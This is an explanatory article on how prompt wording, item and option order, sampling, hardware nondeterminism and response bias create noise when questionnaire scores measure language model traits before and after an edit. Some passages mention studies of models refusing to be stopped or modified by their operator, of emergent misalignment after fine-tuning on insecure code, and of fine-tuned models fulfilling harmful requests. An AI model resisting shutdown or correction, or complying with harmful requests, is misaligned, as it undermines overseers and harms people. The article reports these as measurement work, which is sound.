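# Prompt Sensitivity and Sampling Variance as the Noise Floor for Measuring Language Model Dispositions

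## What a trait or opinion score is, and why it moves when the model has not changed

A disposition is a stable tendency of a language model to answer or act in a certain way, such as a personality trait, a value or an opinion. Researchers usually measure dispositions with questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people. The model responds to each statement by picking an answer from a fixed set, and a program turns the answers into a score. Researchers also use these scores to check the effect of an edit, which is any change to a model's weights (its stored parameters) or activations (the values it computes while processing a text) that is meant to alter its behaviour. The most familiar kind of edit is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. The evaluator scores the model before and after the edit, and the difference between the two scores is called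 the shift.

The same subtraction rarely gives exactly zero for an unchanged model, because scores also vary with the phrasing and order of the questions and with chance in how the model picks its words. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to open models of many sizes and found standard deviations above 0.3 on 5-point scales even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. To interpret a shift, researchers therefore need to know how large a shift these causes can produce by themselves.

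### From answers to a score

Suppose a developer edits a model to make it more extraverted, then checks whether its other traits have changed. Its agreeableness score is 3.90 before the edit and 4.05 after, a shift of +0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The ten statements behind those numbers, called items, come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection whose 50-item questionnaire covers five broad traits with ten items each. Six of the agreeableness items are positively keyed, meaning that agreement raises the trait score ("Sympathize with others' feelings"). The other four are negatively keyed, so agreement lowers it ("Insult people"). Respondents rate each item from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The official IPIP rule scores these answers from 1 to 5 on positively keyed items and from 5 to 1 on negatively keyed ones, then adds up the points. A model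 that rates "Insult people" as very inaccurate therefore earns five points for agreeableness. Dividing the total by the number of items puts the score back on the 1 to 5 scale, so a total of 39 becomes 3.90.

A model receives all this as text. One template, reproduced in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025), defines each number from 1 to 5, tells the model to reply with only a number, and ends with the statement to rate. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then aggregated its ratings into five trait scores per character.

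One pass through ten items can only produce a multiple of 0.1, so a score of 4.05 must be an average over at least two passes. With two passes for each version of the model, a shift of 0.15 is equivalent to three of the twenty answers being one step higher.

Opinion questions often have answers that do not lie on a numerical scale, in which case the score is the share of replies that give a chosen answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models whether they would accept being stopped or modified by their operator, and a second model sorted the replies into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal. The score was the percentage of replies sorted as plain acceptance, the only answer counted as aligned. Counting conditional acceptance as aligned too would have changed every score without any change in the models. Other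 researchers compare the whole distribution of answers with a human one. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) took its human distribution from OpinionQA, a benchmark built on US opinion surveys. A share is an average in which the chosen answer counts as one and every other answer as zero, so the same reasoning about error applies to shares and numerical scores.

Kaplan uses "arm" to mean a model together with everything about how it runs: its weights, system prompt, temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), and whether reasoning is on or off. If the two arms in the running example differ in anything besides the edit, the shift also includes the effect of that difference.

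### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What physically changes |
|---|---|
| Items chosen | Which statements stand in for the trait |
| Wording | The text of the instructions or items, with the meaning held constant |
| Item order | The earlier questions and answers in front of the model when it reads the next item |
| Option order | The sequence or labels of the answers, for example whether 1 or 5 means "Very Accurate" |
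| Persona | A description in the prompt of who the model should answer as |
| Sampling | The random draw that selects each piece of the reply |
| Serving hardware | Rounding in the arithmetic, which varies with the chip and with the other requests in progress |
| Random seed of the edit | The order of the training examples and the starting values of newly added parameters |

A prompt version is one complete choice of instruction text, item wording, item order and option order. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a score when the prompt version changes but its meaning stays the same. Sampling variance is the variation among answers when the same model gets the same prompt repeatedly.

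Whether the choice of items counts as a source of error depends on what the evaluator is claiming. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imagined, infinite population of questions, and aims to estimate the average score over that population. On this view, the ten agreeableness items are a small sample, and another ten would give a somewhat different score. An evaluator can ignore this source of error when asking only how the model answers these ten items, but not when making a claim about agreeableness in general.

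The IPIP website advises that item order and the number of response options make little difference for human respondents, and it lets users reword, shorten and rearrange its scales, so there is no official prompt version. The advice about order does not hold for models. Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the questions was enough to change scores. They asked the questions one by one within a running conversation, so each new order changed the text that came before each item. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, instead presented every item in a fresh context, so item order could not affect the answers.

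Published measures of sensitivity use different units. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) defines prompt sensitivity as the share of items on which a model's answer changes across three prompt templates. This share does not measure how far the score moves, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

Sampling can change a score because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or here a digit) and then draws one. If a model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" 40%, and the draw follows those probabilities, its answers will average 4.4 over many draws. At temperature 0, the model instead takes the most probable token and answers 4 every time.

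At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer to a fixed prompt nearly every time, but not always. Computers round the results of their additions, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of adding. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast inference software chooses that order according to how many requests it is processing together, and a difference in the last digit can reverse the choice between two almost tied tokens. Users rarely control this, since many servers batch their prompts with other people's without notice, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model Qwen3-8B answered a fixed prompt at temperature 0, alone and in batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, its output departed from the stand-alone output at the 58th token; in batches of 32 and 128, it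 did not. The type and number of graphics processors also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), where higher-precision arithmetic removed almost all of the variation. These differences have much more opportunity to affect a reply that follows a long stretch of reasoning than a one-digit answer, because one changed token alters the text on which all later tokens depend.

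Unlike everything else in the table, the random seed of the edit is part of the intervention, so its effect would remain even if measurement were perfect. The seed fixes the order of training batches and the initial parameter values, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes, so two fine-tuning runs on identical data with different seeds produce slightly different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of each model with different seeds and measured the share of harmful requests that each copy fulfilled. The share varied most for a small Llama model, from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Seed variation can be ignored when testing whether this particular edited model is more agreeable, but showing that this way of raising extraversion also raises agreeableness requires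 several edited models trained with different seeds.

### Random error, systematic error and the standard error

Random error changes from one measurement to the next and averages out as measurements accumulate. Systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, and no amount of repetition removes it. Meyer and colleagues write a single questionnaire answer as a sum that contains both:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

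Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1 to 5 scale), θ is the model's level on the trait, and k is +1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a negatively keyed one. The term b is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says, and ε is random noise. Questionnaires include negatively keyed items so that evaluators can separate the trait from response bias. A higher trait level pushes the raw answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas response bias pushes them in the same direction.

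The agreeableness scale only partly separates the trait from the bias toward higher numbers. After reverse scoring, the bias adds b to six items and subtracts it from four, so the average contains the trait level plus 0.2b. Repeating the questionnaire a thousand times reduces the noise but does not change the 0.2b. If an edit raised the model's answer to every item by 0.75 points before reverse scoring, agreeableness would rise by 0.15, the shift in the example, even though the trait had not changed.

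Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes a bias that both arms share, but not one that the edit itself creates. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale, 1 or 5, in 29.8% of its answers to a personality questionnaire before fine-tuning, 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code. Some of the rise to 60.4% may reflect real changes in what the model expressed. But a model that already scores above the midpoint, as the one in the example does, will score even higher if it simply starts answering 5 where it used to answer 4.

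The design of a measurement partly determines which errors are random. If the evaluator uses a single wording throughout, its effect on the score recurs in every repetition and acts as a systematic error. When the evaluator uses twenty wordings drawn from a larger set, the effect varies between wordings and begins to average out.

The standard deviation of the answers measures how widely individual answers vary. The standard error of a score measures how far the score would typically be from the value it estimates if the whole measurement were repeated many times. If the answers are independent, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Collecting more answers reduces the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

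The question-level measure used by Tosato and colleagues is the standard deviation of answers to one question across runs, so a value of 0.3 does not by itself mean that noise would hide a shift of 0.15 in a ten-item score. If ten items each varied by 0.3 independently, the score from one pass would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the average of 25 passes would have a standard error of about 0.02. Real items may not vary independently, because a new question order can shift several answers in the same direction, which makes the score vary more. The two arms may also differ in noise, which is a reason to estimate the spread in each separately. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), the standard deviation of questionnaire scores was about 15% to 33% lower in fine-tuned models than in their untuned counterparts.

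### Prompt sensitivity in a score and noise in a shift

A trait score can depend heavily on the questionnaire's form. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's agreeableness score on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire had a standard deviation of 5.9 across questionnaire variants, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 0 and 100 correspond to 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, this is about 0.24 of a point, which is more than the shift in the running example.

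A shift of 0.15 may still be detectable despite this noise, because the evaluator is measuring the difference between two arms, and a wording that raises both arms equally cancels out of that difference. The invented figures below show two ways three wordings could produce the same averages, 3.90 and 4.05.

| Wording | Unedited model | Edited model, case A | Shift, case A | Edited model, case B | Shift, case B |
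|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.60 | 3.75 | +0.15 | 4.05 | +0.45 |
| Second | 3.90 | 4.05 | +0.15 | 3.75 | −0.15 |
| Third | 4.20 | 4.35 | +0.15 | 4.35 | +0.15 |
| Average | 3.90 | 4.05 | +0.15 | 4.05 | +0.15 |

The unedited model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases. In case A, the edit raises the score by 0.15 under every wording, so prompt sensitivity adds no uncertainty to the shift. In case B, the effect of the edit depends on the wording, which statisticians call an interaction. The three shifts have a standard deviation of 0.30 and their average has a standard error of about 0.17, so a fourth wording could easily have reversed the sign of the result.

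The cancellation requires a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same items under the same prompt versions and the evaluator analyses the differences. If the unedited model had received the first wording and the edited model the third, the measured shift in case A would have been 0.75. Miller shows that pairing lowers the uncertainty whenever the two models tend to score high and low on the same questions, as we would expect of a model and its edited copy. The same reasoning applies when another model scores free-text replies. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change.

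### Noise floor, detection threshold and minimum detectable shift

The noise floor is the spread of measured shifts when there is no real change. An evaluator can observe it with a null run, which compares a model with itself, so the true shift is zero. A null run captures only the sources of noise that vary within it. For example, asking an unchanged model the same questions twice on one server measures sampling variance, but not the variance from question wording or from the random seed used in an edit.

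When the null run includes every source of variation that affects the real comparison, its spread matches the standard error of the shift, which determines two other quantities. The detection threshold is the smallest observed shift that counts as statistically significant. At the usual 5% level it equals 1.96 standard errors, because a normally distributed error falls farther than that from zero 5% of the time. The minimum detectable shift is the smallest true shift that the design would detect 80% of the time.

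A true shift must be larger than the detection threshold to be detected reliably. Measured shifts scatter around the true one, so if the true shift sits exactly at the threshold, the evaluator misses it about half the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% requires a true shift 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding 0.84 to the threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives the 2.8 standard errors that Kaplan uses. Detecting a real change 90% of the time requires a true shift 1.16 times as large.

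If the standard error of the shift in agreeableness is 0.06, the detection threshold is 0.12 and the minimum detectable shift is 0.17. The observed shift of 0.15 falls between them, so it is statistically significant, but the same design would miss a true shift of 0.15 about three times in ten. The detection threshold is for judging a result already in hand, while the minimum detectable shift helps to decide beforehand whether the questionnaire is precise enough to be worth running. An observed shift of 0.15 is significant only if the standard error is below about 0.077. A design with an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of that size needs a standard error no larger than about 0.054.

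## How item wording and question order move scores

In published tests, rewording the items or switching to another research group's prompt has moved a trait score by more than 0.15 in an unchanged model. Item order matters only when the model can see other items or its own earlier answers. An evaluator therefore has to choose the wordings and item orders before testing whether a 0.15 rise in agreeableness is real.

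### Item order and conversation history

Tosato and colleagues tested item order with their PERSIST framework. They used the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on the same five traits as the IPIP questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The prompt told the model it was in a psychological evaluation and asked for a single digit from 1 to 5. Each model answered the items one by one in a running conversation at temperature 0, in 250 random orders. The researchers computed the standard deviation of each model's answers to each item across the 250 runs.

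Tosato and colleagues count 25 open models in their abstract but list 29 models in the methods section, including two Claude models that are not open. They used six of the 29 only to compare reasoning modes, so the results on question order come from 23. Standard deviations still exceeded 0.3 among models with more than 400 billion parameters, but only three of the open models were that large. Of those three, Llama 3.1 405B ran at temperature 0, while the two DeepSeek models ran at 0.6, where random sampling adds to the variation. In the first preprint, Tosato and colleagues also claimed that reordering could shift scores by 20% of the scale. They dropped that figure from the version published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, where they write only that reordering can introduce large shifts.

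Larger models varied less from run to run. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may partly be a ceiling effect, because larger models also had more extreme trait scores. A model that answers 5 in almost every run has little room to vary. An edit that pushes a trait toward the end of the scale could also make a model look more stable.

The researchers compared the running conversation with a format that presents each item alone. Including the earlier questions and answers greatly increased the variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. Four models are too few to show that large models in general behave this way. *LLMs and Personalities* (2024), which used the Big Five Inventory and another personality questionnaire, also reports substantial variation from reordering, and more variation when the prompt included the conversation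 so far.

Asking all the items in one conversation creates a further problem in the example. If the evaluator mixes extraversion and agreeableness items, the edited model's more extraverted answers become part of the text it reads before later agreeableness items, and its agreeableness score could rise merely because of them. Presenting each item in a fresh context prevents this. Using the same item order for both models does not, because their earlier answers still differ.

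### Personas and reasoning

PERSIST also shows that the assigned persona changes how much answers vary. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a Buddhist monk or a teacher, answers varied less than with the default assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia made them vary more. The abstract attributes higher variability to misaligned personas generally, but the antisocial persona did not differ significantly from the assistant (p = 0.26).

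Some items make little sense for a language model, so the researchers also rewrote the questionnaires, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Scores on the rewritten items varied about as much as scores on the originals, which suggests that poorly suited items are not the main cause of the instability.

Reasoning made answers vary more in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more as their reasoning effort increased. The GPT-OSS models and most of the Qwen3 models also assigned higher probability to the answers they chose, so a high probability does not mean that a model will give the same answer in the next run. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then answers in line with it. They ran this comparison at temperature 0.6 because reasoning models perform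 poorly at 0, so some of the extra variation probably comes from sampling rather than item order. Whatever the cause, reasoning has to be on in both arms of a comparison or off in both.

### Wording of items and instructions

To test wording, Tosato and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model write 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four larger models, while the two did not differ significantly in the 19 smaller ones. An evaluator who avoids order effects by presenting every item in a fresh context therefore still has to account for variation from wording.

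The wording around the items can also affect scores. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave 300 IPIP items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using each of three prompts from other research groups. The first prompt offered lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", the second offered numbered options from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and the third asked for a number from 1 for agree to 5 for disagree. ChatGPT's agreeableness scores were 3.72, 3.08 and 2.68, respectively. Comparing each pair of prompts on five traits gave 15 comparisons per model, and at least 11 were statistically significant in every model.

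ChatGPT's other four scores fell in the same order, including neuroticism, which went from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52. A model that had become less agreeable and less conscientious would probably not also become calmer. The prompts probably affected how ChatGPT used the answer scale more than they affected what it expressed about itself.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave the Big Five Inventory in 2,500 settings, covering every combination of five instruction templates, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. The templates included instructions from the three research groups whose prompts Gupta and colleagues had borrowed. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, no template's average agreeableness score differed from that of the other four by more than 0.04.

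Item wording had a larger effect. When each version of the items was compared with the average of the other four, one gave an agreeableness score 0.17 higher and another gave a score 0.12 lower. These two versions were about 0.23 apart, although the researchers had checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning. On extraversion, the highest and lowest versions were about 0.44 apart.

The small effect of the templates suggests that the large gaps in ChatGPT's scores came mainly from the answer format attached to each prompt, since Huang and colleagues varied the format separately from the instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different questionnaires. Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that they took the average answer while Gupta and colleagues took the most likely one. This cannot explain much, because both groups ran their models at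 or very near temperature 0, where the two are almost the same.

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* counts changed answers instead of comparing scores. Prompt sensitivity is the share of items whose answer changes across three prompt templates, and paraphrase sensitivity is the share whose answer changes between the original wording and one paraphrase. On the Big Five Inventory, prompt sensitivity averaged 37% and paraphrase sensitivity 23% across eight models. Three answers have more chances to disagree than two, so this difference does not show that templates matter more than paraphrases.

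Converting the 23% into a change in score requires assuming how far each answer moves and in which direction. On a ten-item scale, 23% means that two or three answers change. If each moves one step in a random direction, the score typically moves by about 0.15, the shift in the running example. If they all move one step in the same direction, the score moves by 0.2 or 0.3.

### From single answers to a ten-item score

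The standard deviations of 0.3 in PERSIST are for single items, and would shrink to about 0.09 in a ten-item score if the items varied independently. If the items tend to rise and fall together, less of the variation cancels. With an average correlation of r between the items after reverse scoring, the formula becomes:

standard deviation of the average = 0.3 × √((1 + 9r) ÷ 10)

| Average correlation between items | Standard deviation of the ten-item score |
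|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The correlation between changes in item scores depends on what the evaluator varies. A paraphrase of one item directly affects only that item, so the effects of ten paraphrases largely cancel. A change in the instructions affects all ten items. Item order can also move several answers together, because one early answer can influence many later ones. The correlation can be negative too. If a new instruction raises every raw answer, the scores of the six positively keyed items go up and those of the four negatively keyed items go down, so the average varies less than it would if the items were independent.

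Items can move together strongly. Across the 2,500 settings tested by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's agreeableness score had a standard deviation of 0.81. The standard deviation of an answer between 1 and 5 is at most 2, which occurs when half the answers are 1 and half are 5. If the scale's nine items varied independently, the score's standard deviation would be at most 2 ÷ √9, or about 0.67. The observed value is higher, so the items cannot have varied independently. One possible cause is that the model sometimes read the answer scale backwards, which would turn a score of 4.3 into 1.7.

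Adding items to a test does not remove an effect that all the items share. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduces TRAIT, a test with 8,000 questions about everyday situations, or about 1,000 for each of its eight traits. GPT-4's agreeableness score still varied with the prompt template, at 85.1, 87.8 and 83.7 out of 100 for the three templates. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 4.1 points, equivalent to 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 5.

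### Why some researchers find the scores reliable

Huang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer consistently. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they compared how much scores varied across prompts with how much they vary across people. The standard deviation for agreeableness was 0.38 across all the settings, against about 0.7 in a large human sample. This supports their claim that the model leans toward a particular profile rather than answering at random.

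The human figure is a lenient standard for judging an edit because it measures how much people differ from one another, and one person who takes a reworded questionnaire would presumably vary much less. A standard deviation of 0.38 is also more than twice the 0.15 shift in the example. GPT-4-Turbo fails even this standard on agreeableness, where its 0.81 exceeds the human 0.7.

Huang and colleagues also reported that item order had no effect, which seems to contradict PERSIST. In a subset of 100 settings, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average agreeableness score was 4.16 with the original order, 4.19 with one fixed shuffle and 4.15 with a different random order in each setting. But Tosato and colleagues measured how individual orders push the score up or down, which can happen even when the average over many settings stays the same. Huang and colleagues also put 17 to 27 items into a single prompt, whereas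 PERSIST gave one item at a time and kept the model's answers in the conversation. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, random orders did not increase the spread of agreeableness scores, so order probably added little to the variation from language, labels and wording.

They also tracked GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, during which the model changed version. Agreeableness ranged from 4.11 to 4.37. Among the highest and lowest scores for each trait, only that 4.37 differed significantly from the average. An evaluator who scores the two arms of a hosted model months apart could therefore mistake a version change for an effect of the edit. It is safer to run both arms in the same period and record the exact version.

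Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested whether questionnaires given to language models meet the standards psychologists set for tests of people. They gave 18 models a 300-item IPIP questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory under 1,250 prompts each. Every prompt combined one of 50 short biographies, such as a few lines about a person who works in an animal shelter, with different instructions and answer scales. They presented each item separately, so item order could not affect scores, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

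Like its earlier version, the peer-reviewed paper *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, concludes that some models' scores are reliable and valid under specific prompting configurations. The evidence is stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of n items is:

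alpha = n ÷ (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together across respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues treated each prompt as a respondent, so a high alpha means that a prompt that raises one agreeableness item tends to raise the others too. This is good evidence that the items measure something in common, but it also means that averaging them will not cancel the effect of the prompt. With ten equally variable items, an alpha of 0.9 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.47 between items. If each item had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.09 if the items were uncorrelated.

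Much of the correlation in that experiment may come from the biographies, which an evaluator would normally hold fixed when testing an edit. Gupta and colleagues raise a related objection. They compare the method to asking one person to play many characters, testing each character, and then using the results to claim that the person's own scores are reliable. The items do correlate when a model plays different people, but a high alpha is little help in predicting how far one model's score will move when only the wording changes.

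### Choosing wordings and orders, and checking them

For the agreeableness example, the evaluator should present each item in a fresh context, which removes order effects and keeps extraversion answers from influencing agreeableness answers. If the claim is about how the model answers a whole questionnaire in conversation, the evaluator should instead draw a new random item order for each prompt version and use the same list of orders for both arms.

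The next step is to write the paraphrases. A language model can draft them, but people need to check that each one keeps the strength, frequency and direction of the original item. The examples below are invented.

| Original item | Acceptable paraphrase | Paraphrase that changes the meaning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult people | Say insulting things to others | Am sometimes rude to people | "Sometimes" and "rude" make it weaker |
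| Sympathize with others' feelings | Feel sympathy for what others are feeling | Understand how others feel | A person can understand a feeling without sympathy |
| Insult people | Make insulting remarks to people | Avoid insulting people | The item now runs in the opposite direction |

The items that Tosato and colleagues adapted for language models would fail this check. They changed an item about being willing to say anything to get one's way into "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal", a broader claim. Such rewrites create a new questionnaire, so they do not belong in a set of paraphrases.

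Automatic checks can catch gross errors in paraphrases. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* used BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, to match each paraphrased question with its original among 100 questions on the same trait. The match was correct 98.8% of the time. The paper also measured word overlap, because a paraphrase that copies nearly every word tests very little. Neither check reliably catches a change in strength. "Am sometimes rude to people" is weaker than "Insult people" but may still be closer to it than to any other item on the scale. A better test of strength is to show readers both statements, without telling them which is the original, and ask whether one is stronger.

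Researchers have not agreed on how many prompt versions to use. Gupta and colleagues used three prompts, Huang and colleagues five versions of the items, and Tosato and colleagues 100 paraphrases. The choice depends partly on how precisely the evaluator needs to know the spread between versions. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their standard deviation from k versions is typically off by a fraction of 1 ÷ √(2(k − 1)), which is 50% with three versions, 24% with ten and 16% with twenty. Three versions can show that wording matters, but give only a rough idea of how much. Ten is a reasonable minimum for a pilot, and the number for the main test depends on how precisely the evaluator needs to measure the shift.

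Each version should combine one instruction text with a separately drawn wording for every item. If the evaluator takes all ten items from one batch of paraphrases, any trait the paraphrases share, such as stronger language, will shift the scores on several items in the same direction. With separate draws, more of these effects cancel within each version. Both arms must receive the same versions.

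When a paraphrase changes an item's meaning, the change usually shows in the answers to that item. To check for this, the evaluator can give all the wordings to the unedited model and a few unrelated models before looking at any results from the edited model. Suppose nine wordings of "Insult people" average 1.2 and the tenth averages 2.6. If the gap appears in every model and under every instruction, the tenth wording probably has a different meaning. A gap in only one model is more likely to be ordinary prompt sensitivity.

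In Huang and colleagues' results, one version of the items lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's extraversion score by 0.29 relative to the other versions, but moved none of the other four traits by more than 0.07. These differences are averages over all the instructions, languages and answer formats, so the cause was probably in the extraversion items. A model that misread the answer scale would probably shift on several traits. Comparing the extraversion items one by one would show whether a few of them account for the drop.

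If a wording changes an item's meaning, the evaluator should rewrite it or remove it from both arms. A wording that draws unusual answers from only one model should stay in, because removing it would understate prompt sensitivity.

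## Answer options and response bias

After choosing the wordings, the evaluator has to decide how to label and order the answer options, and whether 5 means "Very Accurate" or "Very Inaccurate". Each of these choices can move a trait score by more than 0.15 in an unchanged model. Editing a model can also change how it uses the scale, which raises or lowers the score even if the trait stays the same.

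### How the format changes an answer

A model answers a rating question by producing the token for one of the options. The probability of that token depends on the item, the token itself and where the token appears in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises older experiments in which models favoured answers that were common words or had appeared near the end of the prompt. The paper finds that current models, including reasoning models, still strongly favour certain answers before taking the question into account.

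Option order determines which answer comes first or last, labels determine which token the model has to produce, and scale direction determines whether a high number means agreement. Reversing a numbered scale usually changes both the position of each answer and its number, so a reversal can show that the format affects responses but not whether position or numbering is responsible.

Gupta and colleagues reversed the scale in each of their three prompts. The table gives the resulting agreeableness scores for two of their four models.

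| Answer format | ChatGPT, original | ChatGPT, reversed | Llama 2 70B, original | Llama 2 70B, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 3.72 | 3.93 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Numbered options | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.59 | 2.98 |
| A number from 1 to 5, no list of options | 2.68 | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.00 |

All six differences are larger than 0.15. Across five traits and three prompts, reversing the option order made a statistically significant difference in 8 of 15 comparisons for Llama 2 70B and in at least 14 of 15 for ChatGPT. Human personality scores did not depend on option order in the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite.

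Some of these scores may not measure traits. With lettered options in reverse order, ChatGPT scored between 3.93 and 4.05 on all five traits, and its scores on the 60 neuroticism items had a standard deviation of 0.13. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT chose the same option almost every time and that the published figures are averages taken before reverse scoring. If so, the table measures how readily each model agreed with statements under each format.

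*R.U.Psycho* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for giving psychological questionnaires to language models and tests answer reversal on the Beck Depression Inventory. The inventory has 21 questions with four answers each, numbered 0 to 3, and higher numbers indicate more severe depression. The reversed version listed the most depressed answer first, so higher numbers indicated less depression. The researchers converted both versions to the same scale. They collected 5,250 responses per model at temperature 1, equivalent to 250 completed questionnaires.

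Reversing the answer options significantly lowered the depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama, moving both into a different severity category, while Qwen's score rose slightly. GPT-4o mini and Llama therefore tended to choose later or higher-numbered answers, which indicate depression in the original version and its absence in the reversed one.

### Separating position, word and agreement

To find out which part of the format causes a bias, an evaluator has to vary each part independently. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. (This is Haonan Huang, not the Huang cited for the study with 2,500 settings.) Half the questions were about whether the model approved of an action, and half were about whether it opposed the action. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one version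 and no to the other. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning tended to answer no to both questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no bias, its bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's formulas split this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. When "no" came first, the two effects opposed each other, so the bias was −0.49.

Huang then replaced yes and no with A and B, and varied which letter stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had shown almost no bias with yes and no (−0.08), but with the letters it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it and wherever it appeared. A test of agreement bias, the tendency to agree whatever the item says, therefore has to use the same labels as the questionnaire.

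Researchers have found biases in both directions. Braun's 2025 test of 37,975 question variants, as summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found a lean toward "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models leaned toward the first option and the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned toward the last, but changing the option labels could reverse the direction. Because there is no standard correction, evaluators have to measure the bias in both arms, using the same format as the evaluation.

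### How an unbalanced scale turns agreement into a trait score

Suppose a scale has eight positively keyed items and two negatively keyed ones, and an edit makes the model 0.3 points readier to agree with anything. The scores on the eight positively keyed items rise by 0.3. On the other two, more agreement means a lower trait score, so the scores fall by 0.3. The average changes by:

0.3 × (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.18

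This is more than the 0.15 in the running example, although the trait has not changed. The same edit would have different effects on ten-item scales with other proportions of negatively keyed items.

| Positively keyed items | Negatively keyed items | False shift in the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.18 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The IPIP agreeableness scale, with six and four, is fairly well protected.

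On a balanced scale, the effects of a greater tendency to agree cancel exactly only if every answer can shift. If the model already gives a 5 to every positively keyed item, those answers cannot rise, so the tendency raises only the answers to negatively keyed items. On a scale with five items of each kind, the trait score would then fall by 0.15.

### Response orthogonality

Meyer and colleagues define a scale's response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias push the raw answer in opposite directions. On a scale with mostly positively keyed items, these are the negatively keyed items. A scale is fully orthogonal when half its items are positively keyed and half negatively keyed.

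Their study compared 56 instruction-tuned models with 20,993 people on a 300-item IPIP questionnaire. For each respondent, the researchers averaged the raw answers to the positively and negatively keyed items of a trait separately, then computed the correlation between the two averages across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree. In their model of an answer, the share of the variation due to response bias is:

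share due to response bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

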